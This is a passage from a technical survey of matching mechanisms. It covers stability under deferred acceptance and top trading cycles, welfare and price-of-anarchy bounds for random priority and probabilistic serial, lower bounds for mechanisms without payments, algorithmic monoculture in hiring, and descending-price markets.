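A cycle makes an unstable equilibrium possible because j's application can set off a chain of displacements that ends with her own rejection. Suppose j wants only the first school, l prefers the first school to the second, and i prefers the second to the first. If j submits an empty list, i and l both get their first choices. If j applied to the first school, she would displace l, who would displace i at the second school, who would then displace j at the first. She gains nothing by applying, so her empty list is part of an equilibrium,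 and she and the first school block the equilibrium outcome.

Without cycles, no student can change anyone else's place under DA without changing her own. Suppose a student and a school block an equilibrium outcome, and the student submits her complete true list instead. She does at least as well as before, because honesty is optimal without a cap. If she did better, she could have gotten the better school by listing it alone, so the original lists would not have been an equilibrium. Her place is therefore unchanged, and so is everyone else's. The student and school still block this outcome, which is a contradiction because DA's outcome can't have a blocking pair that includes a student who reported honestly.

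Priorities have no cycles if every school ranks students in the same order, such as by one exam score or one lottery number per student. Neighbourhood and sibling priorities easily create cycles, and Haeringer and Klijn doubt that real districts have priorities without them.

They also study top trading cycles, in which students in effect trade their priorities. Each student points to her favourite remaining school, and each school points to its highest-priority remaining student. Whenever the arrows form a loop, each student in it gets the school she points to. The cap on list length does not change the mechanism's equilibrium outcomes, but guaranteeing that they are stable requires a condition on priorities at least as strict as the one for DA. The Boston mechanism does best on stability, because its equilibrium outcomes are stable for all strict priorities.

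The order changes if the aim is to avoid equilibria in which some students could be made better off without making others worse off. Haeringer and Klijn show that, for both DA and the Boston mechanism, this requires priorities that allow only one stable matching whatever the students' preferences. With one seat per school, all schools must rank the students identically. Top trading cycles requires a weaker condition when schools have several seats, but the same condition when each has one.

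## Random priority and probabilistic serial

Unlike schools, dormitory rooms and work shifts usually have no priority order over the people who want them. When n agents share n such items, only the agents have preferences to report, so there are no blocking pairs to count and welfare is the natural objective. Any fixed order of choosing would favour somebody, so mechanisms for this problem usually involve a lottery, and "welfare" below means expected welfare.

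### Why the values need a common scale

Multiplying all of one agent's values by 1,000 changes total welfare but not which lottery she prefers. Suppose all n agents rank the items in the same order, agent 1 values the top item at V, and all other values are close to 0. A mechanism that uses only these rankings and treats agents alike gives her that item with probability 1/n. Expected welfare is then about 1/n of the optimum, which is no better than assigning the items at random. Asking agents for their values would not help, because any of them can report a large V without penalty.

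*Social Welfare in One-Sided Matching Mechanisms* (Christodoulou, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2015) therefore uses unit-sum scaling, where each agent's values are non-negative and add up to 1. An agent who wants only one item values it at 1, and an agent who would be equally happy with any of ten items values each at 0.1. This assumption matters because it gives picky agents more weight on the items they want than it gives flexible agents. Another common choice is unit-range scaling, which sets each agent's value for her best item to 1 and for her worst to 0. The upper bounds below have the same order under both scalings.

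### Two ways to run the lottery

Random priority, also called random serial dictatorship, puts the agents in a random order. Each agent in turn receives the item she listed highest among those left.

Anna Bogomolnaia and Hervé Moulin introduced probabilistic serial in 2001. It treats each item as one unit of probability, which the agents "eat" between time 0 and time 1. Each agent eats at speed 1 from the item she listed highest among those not yet finished. The share of an item that an agent has eaten is her probability of receiving it. There is always a lottery over matchings that produces exactly these probabilities.

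The example below uses rankings from *Equilibria Under the Probabilistic Serial Rule* (Aziz, Gaspers and colleagues, 2015), with values chosen to add up to 1.

| | Item A | Item B | Item C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Agent 3 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The highest possible welfare is 1.32. If all agents report their preferences honestly under random priority, agent 1 gets A in five of the six orders. She misses it only when agent 3 chooses first and takes B, and agent 2 chooses next and takes A.

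Under probabilistic serial, when all three report honestly, agents 2 and 3 finish B at time 1/2, when agent 1 has eaten half of A. Agent 2 then joins agent 1 on A, and they finish it at time 3/4. Agent 3 moves to C at time 1/2, the other two join at time 3/4, and all three finish it together.

| | Random priority, honest | Probabilistic serial, honest | Probabilistic serial, agent 1 lists B first |
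|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's chances of A, B, C | 5/6, 0, 1/6 | 3/4, 0, 1/4 | 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 |
| Agent 2's chances | 1/6, 1/2, 1/3 | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 |
| Agent 3's chances | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 |
| Agent 1's expected value | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Agent 2's expected value | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Agent 3's expected value | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Welfare | 1.30 | 1.29 | 1.22 |

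In the last column, agent 1 gains by misreporting. She has little competition for A, so she can eat some of B first and then return to A. She gives up a quarter of A for a third of B, which benefits her whenever she values B at more than three quarters of her value for A. No agent can then gain by changing her own list, so this is an equilibrium. The truthful comparison is 1.29/1.22, or about 1.06.

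An agent cannot gain from such a lie under random priority, because her list has no effect on which items remain when her turn comes. Under probabilistic serial, no honest agent would prefer someone else's lottery, because at every moment she is eating her favourite remaining item as fast as anyone else eats. Random priority does not guarantee this. If agent 2 liked A almost as much as B, she would envy agent 1's 5/6 chance of A, since her own chances of A and B total only 2/3.

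Wang, Wei and Zhang (2020) proved in *Bounded Incentives in Manipulating the Probabilistic Serial Rule* that a lie can multiply an agent's expected value by at most 1.5 if there are at least as many agents as items. Li, Sun and Xing (2024) showed in *Bounding the Incentive Ratio of the Probabilistic Serial Rule* that the limit is 2 − 1/2^(n−1) if items may outnumber agents. Finding the best lie is also NP-hard. But these results do not limit how much other agents lose. In the example, agent 1 gains 0.03 by lying and agent 3 loses 0.10.

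### Random priority when agents misreport

Random priority is strategy-proof, but so is Bailey's majority election, where it is an equilibrium for everyone to vote for the worse candidate.

With strict preferences, random priority has no equilibrium of this kind. An honest list gets an agent the best item left in every order of choosing, so no other list does better in any order. In equilibrium, the list she submits must do as well on average as an honest one, so it too must get her the best item left in every order. The first agent to choose therefore takes the item she would have taken if everyone had been honest, as does the second, and so on. Misreports in equilibrium therefore don't change who gets what, and the truthful comparison is exactly 1 at every equilibrium.

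Ties in an agent's values can lead to equilibria that differ in welfare. Suppose agent 1 values items A and B at 0.5 each, while agent 2 values A at 1 and B at 0. If agent 1 lists B first, welfare is 1.5. If she lists A first, she gets A half the time, leaving agent 2 with B, and expected welfare is 1. Both are equilibria because agent 1 does not care which item she gets.

The upper bound on the loss covers all these equilibria. It follows from a counting argument in *Social welfare in one-sided matchings* (Filos-Ratsikas, Frederiksen and Zhang, 2014). The paper first reduces the problem to agents who value every item at nearly 0 or nearly 1, but a simplified version of the argument works without this step.

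Let OPT be the welfare of an optimal matching, and call the item it gives an agent her target. Once l agents have chosen, at most l targets have lost their agent and at most l have lost their item. No target is worth more than 1, so the targets that waiting agents can still get are worth at least OPT − 2l in total. The next agent to choose is equally likely to be any of the n − l who are waiting, and if her target is available she takes something at least as good. Her expected value is therefore at least (OPT − 2l)/n. Adding this up over the rounds until OPT − 2l reaches 0 gives

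welfare ≥ OPT² ÷ (4n)

This bound is weak when OPT is small, but welfare in every equilibrium is also at least 1. An agent who reports honestly is among the first k to choose with probability k/n, and then gets one of her k favourite items. She therefore does at least as well as under the uniform lottery, which gives her each item with probability 1/n and is worth 1/n to her. No equilibrium can give any of the n agents less than this, since she could report honestly instead.

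The loss is thus at most the smaller of OPT and 4n/OPT, which never exceeds 2√n, so the price of anarchy of random priority is at most 2√n. In *Efficiency of Truthful and Symmetric Mechanisms in One-sided Matching*, Adamczyk, Sankowski and Zhang (2014) proved a slightly better bound of √(en), or about 1.65√n, for honest reports under unit-range scaling.

### Probabilistic serial when agents misreport

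Probabilistic serial needs a different argument because agents lie in equilibrium and their lies change the outcome. Christodoulou and colleagues ask what each agent could get by listing her target first. In equilibrium she must already be doing at least that well, so they do not need to work out what the equilibrium lists look like.

1. *Every agent can secure the uniform lottery.* By time k/n, the agents have eaten exactly k units in total, so an honest agent's k favourite items can't all have run out earlier. Until then she eats only those items, which gives her one of them with probability at least k/n. As under random priority, each agent gets at least 1/n in equilibrium and welfare is at least 1.

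2. *Listing an item first does not bring other agents to it sooner.* Suppose an item lasts until time T in equilibrium, and agent i now lists it first. While she is eating it, she eats nothing else, so the other items last at least as long as before. The other agents therefore move on to her item no earlier than they used to.

3. *The item still lasts until at least T/4.* If nobody else reaches it before T/4, this is immediate. Otherwise agent i eats less than a quarter of it alone and at most half of the rest, which leaves more than a quarter for the others. In equilibrium, the others ate at most the whole item by time T, and they ate it at a rate that never fell, because nobody leaves an item until it is finished. Eating a quarter of it therefore took them at least a quarter of T. They now arrive no earlier, so it takes them at least as long.

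4. *Few items run out early.* Number the items in the order they run out in equilibrium. When item j runs out, the agents have eaten at least j units in total, so its lifetime is at least j/n.

5. *These facts combine into a bound.* If item j is an agent's target and she values it at w, listing it first would let her eat it until at least j/(4n). Her equilibrium value is therefore at least w × j/(4n). Given OPT, the sum of these amounts is smallest when all the value is in the items that run out first. If OPT is a whole number k, the worst case has k targets worth 1 each, and welfare is at least (1 + 2 + … + k)/(4n), or k(k + 1)/(8n).

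Christodoulou and colleagues round this to a loss of at most 8n/(k − 1). Since welfare is at least 1, the loss is also at most k. The two bounds are equal when k is of order √n, so the price of anarchy is at most of order √n.

### The bound for 100 agents

With n = 100, √n is 10, but the guarantee from this proof is about 29, as the table shows. For each value of OPT, the guarantee is the smaller of the lottery bound and the bound from listing the target first.

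| OPT | Lottery bound | Listing bound, lifetime cut to 1/4 | Listing bound, lifetime cut to 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 89 | 36 |
| 20 | 20 | 42 | 19 |
| 29 | 29 | 29 | 13 |
| 50 | 50 | 16 | 8 |
| 100 | 100 | 8 | 4 |

The last column uses a sharper version of step 3, derived here and not in their paper. If agent i lists the item first, she eats t of it by time t. The others eat at most t/T by then, since in equilibrium they ate at most one unit by time T at a rate that never fell. The item runs out when the two amounts add to 1, so it lasts until at least T/(1 + T), which is at least T/2. In the three-agent example, agent 1's lie made B run out at time 1/3 instead of 1/2, the earliest time this bound allows.

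Step 5 then gives welfare of at least OPT²/(4n), the same bound as for random priority. The price of anarchy of probabilistic serial is therefore also at most 2√n, or 20 for 100 agents.

Even this bound can be far too pessimistic for a particular market. If OPT is 100, every agent wants a different item and nothing else, so each agent's only sensible choice is to list her item first. There is then no loss, although the table allows a factor of 4.

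### Mixed strategies, private information and smoothness

The proof uses equilibrium only to conclude that no agent gains by listing her target first. The claim about lifetimes holds for every set of lists, so it also holds on average when agents choose their lists at random. Christodoulou and colleagues use this to extend the bound to coarse correlated equilibria, which include mixed Nash equilibria. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a joint lottery picks everyone's list, and no agent gains by committing in advance to a fixed list of her own.

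The counting argument also applies to random priority. It uses only the fact that any list an agent submits with positive probability must get her the best item left in every order that can occur.

The private-information case is harder because an agent can't tell which item is her target without knowing the others' values. Christodoulou and colleagues assume that values are independent draws from known distributions, but their proof lets an agent's alternative list depend on the others' actual values, which she doesn't know. A trick much like the imitation strategy for the Boston mechanism can repair this step. The agent draws imaginary values for the others from the known distributions, works out her target in that imaginary market, and lists it first. The imaginary market has the same distribution as the real one and does not depend on the lists the others submit, so the lifetime argument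 applies on average and the bound holds.

Tim Roughgarden's smoothness method extends price of anarchy bounds in much the same way. A game is smooth if, for every set of strategies with welfare W, the agents' values from switching one at a time to their strategies in an optimal outcome add up to at least λ × OPT − μ × W, where OPT is the optimal welfare. In equilibrium nobody gains by switching, so W is at least that sum and the price of anarchy is at most (1 + μ)/λ. The inequality does not assume an equilibrium, so one can average it over random strategies.

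Christodoulou and colleagues chose not to prove smoothness for probabilistic serial, since that would have required tracking agents' values for items other than their targets. Their inequality about lifetimes serves the same purpose, and with the sharper constant it closely resembles a smoothness bound. It then shows that equilibrium welfare W is at least OPT²/(4n), which is at least OPT/√n − 1 because the difference is the square of OPT/(2√n) − 1. Since W is at least 1, it follows that W ≥ OPT/√n − W, which is the smoothness bound with λ = 1/√n and μ = 1. This again gives an upper bound of 2√n on the price of anarchy.

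### How much of the loss comes from lying

Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues proved that random priority can lose a factor of order √n in welfare even when everyone is honest, and so can any other ordinal mechanism (one that uses only rankings). A price of anarchy of order √n therefore does not by itself show that misreporting does great damage.

With 100 agents, the example has ten popular items, and the other 90 are worth almost nothing to anybody. For each popular item, ten agents rank it first and the other nine popular items next. One of these ten agents values her first choice at almost 1. The other nine agents value every popular item at about 0.1.

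When agents report honestly under probabilistic serial, the popular items all run out at time 0.1. The ten devoted agents get utility 0.1 each and the other 90 get 0.01 each, so welfare is 1.9. Giving the devoted agents their first choices would give welfare of about 10, so the loss is a factor of about 5.3. Random priority does no better. For general n, the same construction loses a factor of more than √n/2.

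Honest reporting is also an equilibrium of probabilistic serial in this market. Whatever one agent reports, the popular items last until about time 0.1, so starting on another item only gets her less of her favourite. The truthful comparison at this equilibrium is therefore 1. Welfare is lost because a ranking does not show which agents are devoted. For 100 agents, the price of anarchy of each mechanism is between 5.3 and 20, and the loss of 5.3 occurs even when every agent reports honestly.

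Mechanisms that use reported numerical values can do slightly better than ordinal ones in small markets. With three agents and unit-range scaling, random priority loses at most a factor of 1.5, the best guarantee possible for an ordinal mechanism. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues reduce this to about 1.43 with a mechanism in which the first agent's chances depend on the value she reports for her second choice. Truthful reporting remains optimal under the formula for those chances. In large markets, however, no mechanism without payments can improve on a loss of order √n under unit-sum scaling.

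When agents report honestly, the worst loss under probabilistic serial is also of order √n. Zhang (2022) proved this in *Tight social welfare approximation of probabilistic serial*, as Garg, Tao and Végh (2025) recount in *Tight Efficiency Bounds for the Probabilistic Serial and Related Mechanisms*. The upper bound follows from the steps above. An honest agent eats only items she likes at least as much as her target until the target runs out, so step 5 works without any reduction in the target's lifetime. The loss is then at most √(2n), or about 14 for 100 agents, compared with 20 in equilibrium.

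The gap between 14 and 20 does not measure the effect of lying, because both figures are upper bounds and different markets may come closest to them. Under probabilistic serial, unlike random priority, lies can lower welfare, as the three-agent example shows, but these proofs do not determine by how much.

Aziz and colleagues looked for the effect directly in small markets. They proved that an equilibrium without randomised lists always exists, although agents who take turns choosing their best replies may cycle forever. They then searched every combination of lists in markets with two to four agents and two to five items, using 300 samples for each setting. A single market with four agents and four items has 331,776 combinations. They drew the rankings from several statistical models and from real data on students bidding for courses.

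The vast majority of equilibria had the same welfare as truthful reporting. Among the rest, slightly more raised welfare than lowered it. The largest rise was under 23% and the largest fall under 18%, so the ratio of truthful welfare to equilibrium welfare stayed between about 0.81 and 1.22. These markets are too small to show how the worst case grows with n, but there is no sign in them that misreporting is usually harmful.

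### Other ways of measuring the loss

The order-√n result depends on measuring welfare as the sum of the agents' values. Garg and colleagues use the geometric mean of the agents' expected values, known as Nash welfare, and prove that probabilistic serial with truthful reports comes within a factor of ln n + 1 of the maximum. For 100 agents this factor is about 5.6, so no other lottery could multiply every agent's value by more than 5.6. In the market with ten popular items, total welfare can rise by a factor of 5.3 only because the devoted agents take the popular items from the other 90.

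The losses can also be larger when each agent receives a bundle of items. Jiang, Vetta and colleagues (2023), in *The Price of Anarchy of the Asymmetric One-Sided Allocation Problem*, study m items and agents who value a bundle at the sum of their values for its items. They prove that the price of anarchy of probabilistic serial is at most of order √n × log m. They also prove a lower bound of order n or log m, whichever is smaller, so some growth with m is unavoidable.

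The two mechanisms perform differently when outcomes are measured by distances instead of values. *Sublinear Metric Distortion for Matching* (Charikar, Haqi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each agent wants a nearby item and the aim is to keep the total distance small. For example, four agents might be on a line at 1, 2, 4 and 8, with items just to the left of 0 and at 2, 4 and 8. The best matching has a total distance of about 1. If the agents choose from left to right, each of the first three takes the next item to her right and the last agent has to go back to the item near 0, for a total of about 15.

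A random order makes this chain less likely, but Charikar and colleagues prove that random priority can still lose a factor of order n/√(log n) with honest reports, close to the known upper bound of order n. Probabilistic serial does much worse with honest reports. Its worst-case loss grows like 1.054^n, which is nearly 200 for 100 agents, ignoring constants.

Almost all of this loss arises at the end, when the nearby items are gone and agents eat small shares of very distant ones. These last shares do little harm under unit-sum scaling, where no item is worth less than 0, but they can do much more when items are measured by distance, which has no upper limit. Charikar and colleagues stop the eating at time 1 − 1/(2n), when every item is at least half eaten. Doubling the shares then leaves enough to form a complete lottery, and the loss falls back to order n.

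## What no mechanism without payments can guarantee

Under random priority and probabilistic serial, n agents only rank n items, and equilibrium welfare can fall below the optimum by a factor of order √n. Christodoulou and colleagues prove that also asking agents how much they value each item improves this worst case by at most a constant factor. If each agent's values add up to 1, every mechanism without payments that has pure equilibria (where nobody randomises her report) has a price of anarchy of at least order √n. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues had shown this only for truthful mechanisms and for those that use only rankings.

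### Two agents with the same best reports

Suppose there are 100 items and each agent gets exactly one. A devoted agent values item 1 at 1 and everything else at 0. A nearly indifferent agent values item 1 at 0.0101 and every other item at just under 0.01. With probability p of getting item 1, the devoted agent's expected value is p and the nearly indifferent agent's is about 0.01 + 0.0001p.

Both agents care only about making p as large as possible, so the same reports are best for both of them under any mechanism, whatever the other agents report. But giving item 1 to the devoted agent adds about 10,000 times as much welfare as giving it to the other.

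The proof uses this to hide devoted agents where an equilibrium serves them badly. With 100 agents it goes as follows.

1. Divide the agents into ten groups of ten. Everyone is nearly indifferent, but the agents in group j slightly prefer item j. Take any equilibrium of this market.
2. Within a group, the ten agents' chances of getting the group's item add up to at most 1, so somebody's chance is at most 1/10. Replace her with a devoted agent who wants only that item and submits the same report.
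3. The reports are still an equilibrium. Each devoted agent has the same best reports as the agent she replaced, and nothing has changed for anyone else.
4. The ten devoted agents contribute at most 10 × 1/10 = 1 to welfare, and the other 90 contribute about 0.01 each. Welfare is therefore at most about 1.9, which Christodoulou and colleagues round up to 3.

Giving the devoted agents their items would produce welfare of 10, plus about 0.9 from everyone else, so the price of anarchy is at least 10.9/1.9, about 5.7. With √n groups of √n agents, the same argument gives a lower bound of roughly √n/2. Random priority and probabilistic serial lose at most a factor of 2√n, so no mechanism can improve on their worst case by more than a factor of about 4.

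The argument applies only to mechanisms that have an equilibrium. It also holds when agents randomise in equilibrium, with p as the average chance.

### Without a lottery

Deterministic mechanisms do far worse, with a price of anarchy of at least order n². An example is 100 agents choosing items in a fixed order. Agent 1 values every item at about 0.01 but slightly prefers lower-numbered ones. Agent 2 values item 1 at almost 1, agent 3 values item 2 at almost 1, and so on. Each of these later agents slightly prefers lower-numbered items among the rest.

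Agent 1 takes item 1, so agent 2 settles for item 2, which agent 3 wanted. Each later agent likewise loses the item they wanted to the agent before them, and total welfare is about 0.01. If agents 2 to 100 had each received the item they wanted, welfare would have been about 99, or roughly 9,900 times as much.

Christodoulou and colleagues find such a market for every deterministic mechanism with pure equilibria. They start with nearly indifferent agents who all rank the items in the same order, take an equilibrium, and number the agents so that agent i gets item i. Then they replace agents 2 to n with the agents just described. Like the agent she replaced, the new agent i prefers only items 1 to i − 1 to item i. Because the mechanism is deterministic, changing her report can help her only if it gets her one of those items. The same change would have helped the agent she replaced, so the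 old reports are still an equilibrium.

The mechanism that maximises total reported value, with a fixed rule for ties, has a worst-case loss of at most order n², so the bound is tight. A lottery cuts the worst-case loss to order √n, a benefit beyond the fairness that people usually cite in defence of lotteries.

### When even the best equilibrium is poor

The construction with ten groups has one bad equilibrium, but the same market may have better ones. The price of stability is also at least of order √n for the many mechanisms that have a safe strategy, meaning a report that does at least as well as the uniform lottery whatever the other agents report. Such a report gives an agent her favourite item with probability at least 1/n, one of her two favourites with probability at least 2/n, and so on.

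Honesty is a safe strategy under random priority and probabilistic serial. It is also safe under any mechanism that uses only rankings and never leaves an honest agent envying someone else's lottery. Under such a mechanism, an honest agent's chance of getting one of her k favourite items is at least as high as any other agent's chance of getting one of those items. These chances add up to k across the n agents, so hers is at least k/n.

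Suppose that in the earlier market with ten popular items, the other 90 items are worth nothing. Ten devoted agents each want a different popular item, and the other 90 agents are flexible and value each popular item at 0.1.

A flexible agent has a safe strategy that gives her an expected value of at least 0.01, so she gets at least that much in every equilibrium. She must therefore receive a popular item with probability at least 0.1. Together, the 90 flexible agents receive at least nine of the ten popular items on average, which leaves at most one for the devoted agents. Welfare is then at most 0.9 + 1 = 1.9 even in the best equilibrium, while the optimum is 10, so the price of stability is at least 10/1.9, or about 5.3.

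Coordinating on a better equilibrium would not reduce the loss in this market. The guarantee causes the loss by entitling people who barely care to an equal share of what a few others badly want.

### A randomly chosen dictator

Christodoulou and colleagues show that the result depends on the safe strategy by describing a mechanism without one. It picks an agent at random, gives her the item she likes best, and assigns everyone else using her report alone. Its price of stability is constant, but its price of anarchy is of order n.

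The dictator doesn't care what the others get, so any assignment of the remaining items can be part of an equilibrium. In the best equilibrium, each agent's report would give the others as much total value as possible. In the market with ten popular items, welfare is 10 when the dictator is devoted. A flexible dictator takes one popular item, worth 0.1 to her, and gives the other nine to agents who want them, for a total of 9.1. Average welfare is 9.19.

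Two lower bounds on this best equilibrium show that the price of stability never exceeds 2. Write OPT for the optimal welfare.

- By taking her favourite item, the dictator displaces at most one other agent from the optimal matching. That agent loses at most 1, so welfare is at least OPT − 1.
- Welfare is also at least 1. If agents value their favourite items at a on average, the dictator expects a. Assigning the remaining items at random would give the others at least 1 − a in total on average, and the best assignment gives them no less.

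The larger of OPT − 1 and 1 is never below OPT/2.

Welfare can be much lower in the worst equilibrium. If every agent wants a different item and nothing else, each could submit a report that gives all the others something worthless. Welfare is then 1, while the optimum is n. The loss can't exceed a factor of n, because each agent has a 1/n chance of choosing first and getting her favourite.

Even the good equilibrium requires the dictator to know everyone's values and use them for the others' benefit, although she gains nothing by doing so. It also requires the flexible agents to accept an expected value of 0.001, a tenth of what the uniform lottery would give them.

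### Values scaled from 0 to 1

The √n argument depends on how one compares different agents' values. If each agent's best item is worth 1 and worst item is worth 0, the nearly indifferent agent and the devoted agent have identical values. Replacing one with the other changes nothing, so the second step of the proof fails.

The bound for deterministic mechanisms falls to order n on this scale, because an agent who gets her first choice contributes 1 instead of about 1/n. Christodoulou and colleagues leave open whether every mechanism must still lose a factor of order √n. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues had already shown that truthful mechanisms must, so agents would have to misreport under any mechanism that did better.

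The nearest substitute is a bound of order n^(1/4) for approximate equilibria, in which agents ignore gains smaller than some δ. This is weak evidence, because the disputed items in the proof are worth only δ² or δ³, so agents may ignore gains larger than the items' entire value.

### More items than agents

When agents can receive several items, a nearly indifferent agent would give up her chance of item 1 for two other items, but a devoted agent would not. They no longer have the same best reports, so the replacement step fails again. Jiang and colleagues recover the √n bound for mechanisms they call fair, which give every agent the same expected number of items whatever she reports.

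The loss can also grow with the number of items, m. Jiang and colleagues' lower bound of order log m for probabilistic serial comes from an example like the following. There are 1,023 items, and many agents want only item 1. Nine other agents want separate blocks of 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512 items, and each values all the items in her block equally. The optimum is 10, one unit of value from item 1 and one from each block.

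Under probabilistic serial, the crowd soon finishes item 1. It can then eat items 2, 3, 4 and so on, in order, without making itself worse off, and it reaches the end of each block before the block's owner has eaten much. With n agents in total, nobody gets more than 4/n, so welfare is at most 4. Doubling the number of items adds 1 to the optimum, but the limit of 4 doesn't change as long as the crowd outnumbers the block owners.

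Random priority can do even worse if each agent takes her whole share in one turn. With 100 agents and 10,000 items, the first agent takes 100 items, which may include the one item that each of the others really wants, and the loss is then a factor of 100. If the mechanism instead draws an agent at random for each item, the worst-case loss still grows at least like log m, up to a limit of order n.

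Jiang and colleagues also study a version of probabilistic serial that uses numerical reports, in which each agent eats several items at once, at speeds proportional to her reported values. They prove the same upper bound for it as for the original. In one of their examples, agent 1 values two items at 2/3 and 1/3, and agent 2 values them at 1/3 and 2/3. Honest reports give each agent 5/9. Agent 1 can raise her value to 7/12 by claiming to want only her favourite item. If both agents exaggerate like this, each gets all of her favourite item, worth 2/3, and neither can do better. Total welfare is 10/9 under honest reports and 4/3 at this equilibrium, so the lies raise welfare and the truthful comparison is about 0.83.

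When agents can take many items, every fair mechanism loses a factor of order n in welfare in some market, even when each agent's values are scaled to run from 0 to 1. For example, suppose one agent values every item at 1 and the others place almost no value on anything but the first item. The best outcome gives that agent nearly everything, but a fair mechanism gives her only an equal share.

### When an item is worth the same to everyone

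The √n construction needs an item that is worth far more to one agent than to another. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, study a hiring market where each candidate is worth the same to every firm, so the construction does not apply. Welfare in this market depends on which candidates get jobs, but not on which firm hires each one.

Firms do not know the candidates' values, so each chooses to take advice from either an algorithm that gives all its users the same ranking or its own human evaluator. They take turns in random order, and each hires the remaining candidate whom its adviser ranks highest. This is random priority, except that a firm's strategic choice is whose ranking to use. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that every firm may prefer the more accurate algorithm even though the firms would do better collectively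 by using their separate, less accurate evaluators.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that equilibrium welfare is at least half the welfare under the best choice of advisers. They fix the order of the firms and compare the equilibrium with that best choice. Each candidate hired under the best choice falls into one of two groups.

- An earlier firm has already hired the candidate in equilibrium. The candidate's value is then part of equilibrium welfare.
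- The candidate is still available when the firm's turn comes. The firm could have switched to the adviser it uses under the best choice. It would then have hired this candidate or someone whom that adviser ranks higher, and on average it would have done at least as well. In equilibrium it does no worse than by switching.

Equilibrium welfare is therefore at least the expected value of each group separately. The two groups together make up the optimum, so the price of anarchy is at most 2.

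The second case requires advice that is "stochastically consistent". This means that, given the two places a pair of candidates occupy and the adviser's ranking of everyone else, the better candidate is at least as likely as the worse one to have the higher place. Common models of noisy rankings, including Mallows' model, have this property.

The bound of 2 is tight for large markets. Suppose one candidate is worth 1, another is worth slightly less, and very many others are worth nothing. Firms can use either of two shared advisers. The first always ranks the best candidate first and the rest at random. The second puts the two good candidates at random places among the first n. If all n firms use the second adviser, they hire both good candidates, but if all use the first, they almost certainly hire only one. No firm gains by being the only one to switch from the first adviser to the second,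 because either gives it about a 1/n chance of a good candidate. With 100 firms, the ratio can reach about 1.98.

Without consistent advice, the loss can be of order n. In one example, three firms hire from six candidates: one worth 3, two worth 0, and three worth slightly less than 1, 2 and 6. The algorithm ranks the candidate worth 3 first, then the two worth 0. The human evaluators rank the other three first, from worst to best. Whatever the other firms do, each firm does slightly better using the algorithm. But if all three use it, they hire candidates worth 3 in total, whereas with the evaluators they would have hired candidates worth almost 9.

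Milder inconsistency raises the price of anarchy less. If the correct order of two candidates is always at least 1 − δ times as likely as the wrong one, the price of anarchy is at most 1 + 1/(1 − δ)², or about 2.23 for δ = 0.1.

These ratios compare the equilibrium with the best use of the available advice, not with the best possible hires. If no adviser gives useful advice, the price of anarchy can be 1 even though the firms hire badly.

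### What payments change

Payments would reveal the difference between the two agents at the start of this section. The devoted agent would pay up to 1 to get item 1 instead of another item, while the nearly indifferent agent would pay about 0.0001, so their best reports would differ. Money would also provide the common scale that the other results require as an assumption.

*High-Welfare Matching Markets via Descending Price* (Bowers and Waggoner, 2022) analyses a market of this kind, which Bo Waggoner and Glen Weyl proposed in 2019. Each participant bids on every possible partner. A price starts very high and falls steadily, and two people match as soon as their bids on each other add up to the price. Both pay their bids, and each gets back a quarter of the price. If nobody values a partner below 0, every equilibrium achieves at least 1/8 of the optimal welfare, counting payments as income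 for whoever runs the market. The price of anarchy is therefore at most 8.

The proof asks what an agent would get by bidding her true values.

1. She would pay exactly what her partner is worth to her, so her gain would be the refund, a quarter of the price at which she matches.
2. Suppose she values her partner in the optimal matching at v, and that in equilibrium both are still unmatched when the price reaches v. With honest bids she would match at a price of v or higher, because her bid on this partner alone would be enough. She would gain at least v/4.
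3. Otherwise, one of the two has already matched at a price of at least v. After refunds, that person's pair has paid at least v/2.
4. In either case, her gain from honest bids plus a quarter of the net payments of her own pair and her optimal partner's pair is at least v/8. In equilibrium she gains at least as much as from honest bids. Summing over all agents counts everybody's gain once and every payment once, which gives total welfare.

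The same factor-of-8 guarantee holds when people know only the distribution of one another's values, and even when they must spend money to discover their own. It also covers the assignment of items, if each item is treated as a partner that always bids 0. But the general lower bound for mechanisms without payments passes 8 only at about 225 agents, so in smaller markets the two results do not prove that payments help.

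People still misreport in this market. Suppose A values C at 11, B values C at 10, and C is equally happy with either. With honest bids, A gets C. If B bids 12, she wins C, pays 12 and gets 3 back, so she gains 1 while welfare falls from 11 to 10.

The guarantee disappears when a match can have a negative value, for example when a worker dislikes a job and needs compensation. If every employer bids far too little and every worker asks for far too much, nobody matches and no one can change this alone. The same failure occurs in the equilibrium where men and women all submit empty lists, and in both cases a pair could escape it together. Bowers and Waggoner prove that welfare is at least a quarter of the optimum if values are fixed and known and no pair can raise its combined gain by changing its bids together. They could not extend this result to private values, because two people who would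 suit each other may not know it.

### Are the worst cases contrived?

The worst case, ten groups of ten nearly indifferent agents with one devoted agent in the worst position in each, is unlikely to arise in practice. *Smoothed and Average-case Approximation Ratios of Mechanisms* (Deng, Gao and Zhang, 2017) shows that if values are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the optimum is on average at most 1 + e, or about 3.7, times the welfare of random priority. It also shows that the loss is bounded by a constant when a little random noise is added to the worst possible values. *Average-case Analysis of the Assignment Problem with Independent Preferences* (Gao and Zhang, 2019) gives a bound of 1/μ for values drawn independently from the same distribution with mean μ, which is 2 in the uniform case.

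We can learn little about the mechanism from these figures, however. With uniform values, assigning the items at random, regardless of reports, would already give an expected welfare of n/2, and the optimum cannot exceed n. It is hard to lose much welfare when most items are worth something to most people. Random noise probably helps for the same reason, since it gives value to items that were worth almost nothing.

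*The Distortion of Prior-Independent b-Matching Mechanisms* (Caragiannis, Gkatzelis and Homrighausen, 2026) uses a more demanding test. Each agent may have her own distribution of values and may care only about her favourite item. The paper assumes only that every item is equally likely to be her favourite (or every bundle of the right size, if she receives several items). Its mechanism needs no knowledge of the distributions and loses at most a factor of e/(e − 1), or about 1.58.

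When everyone receives one item, each agent names her favourite, and each item goes to a random agent among those who named it. As in the first round of the Boston mechanism with random lists, about 63% of agents get their favourites, and each agent has the same chance. Honest reporting is again an equilibrium if agents do not know what the others want.

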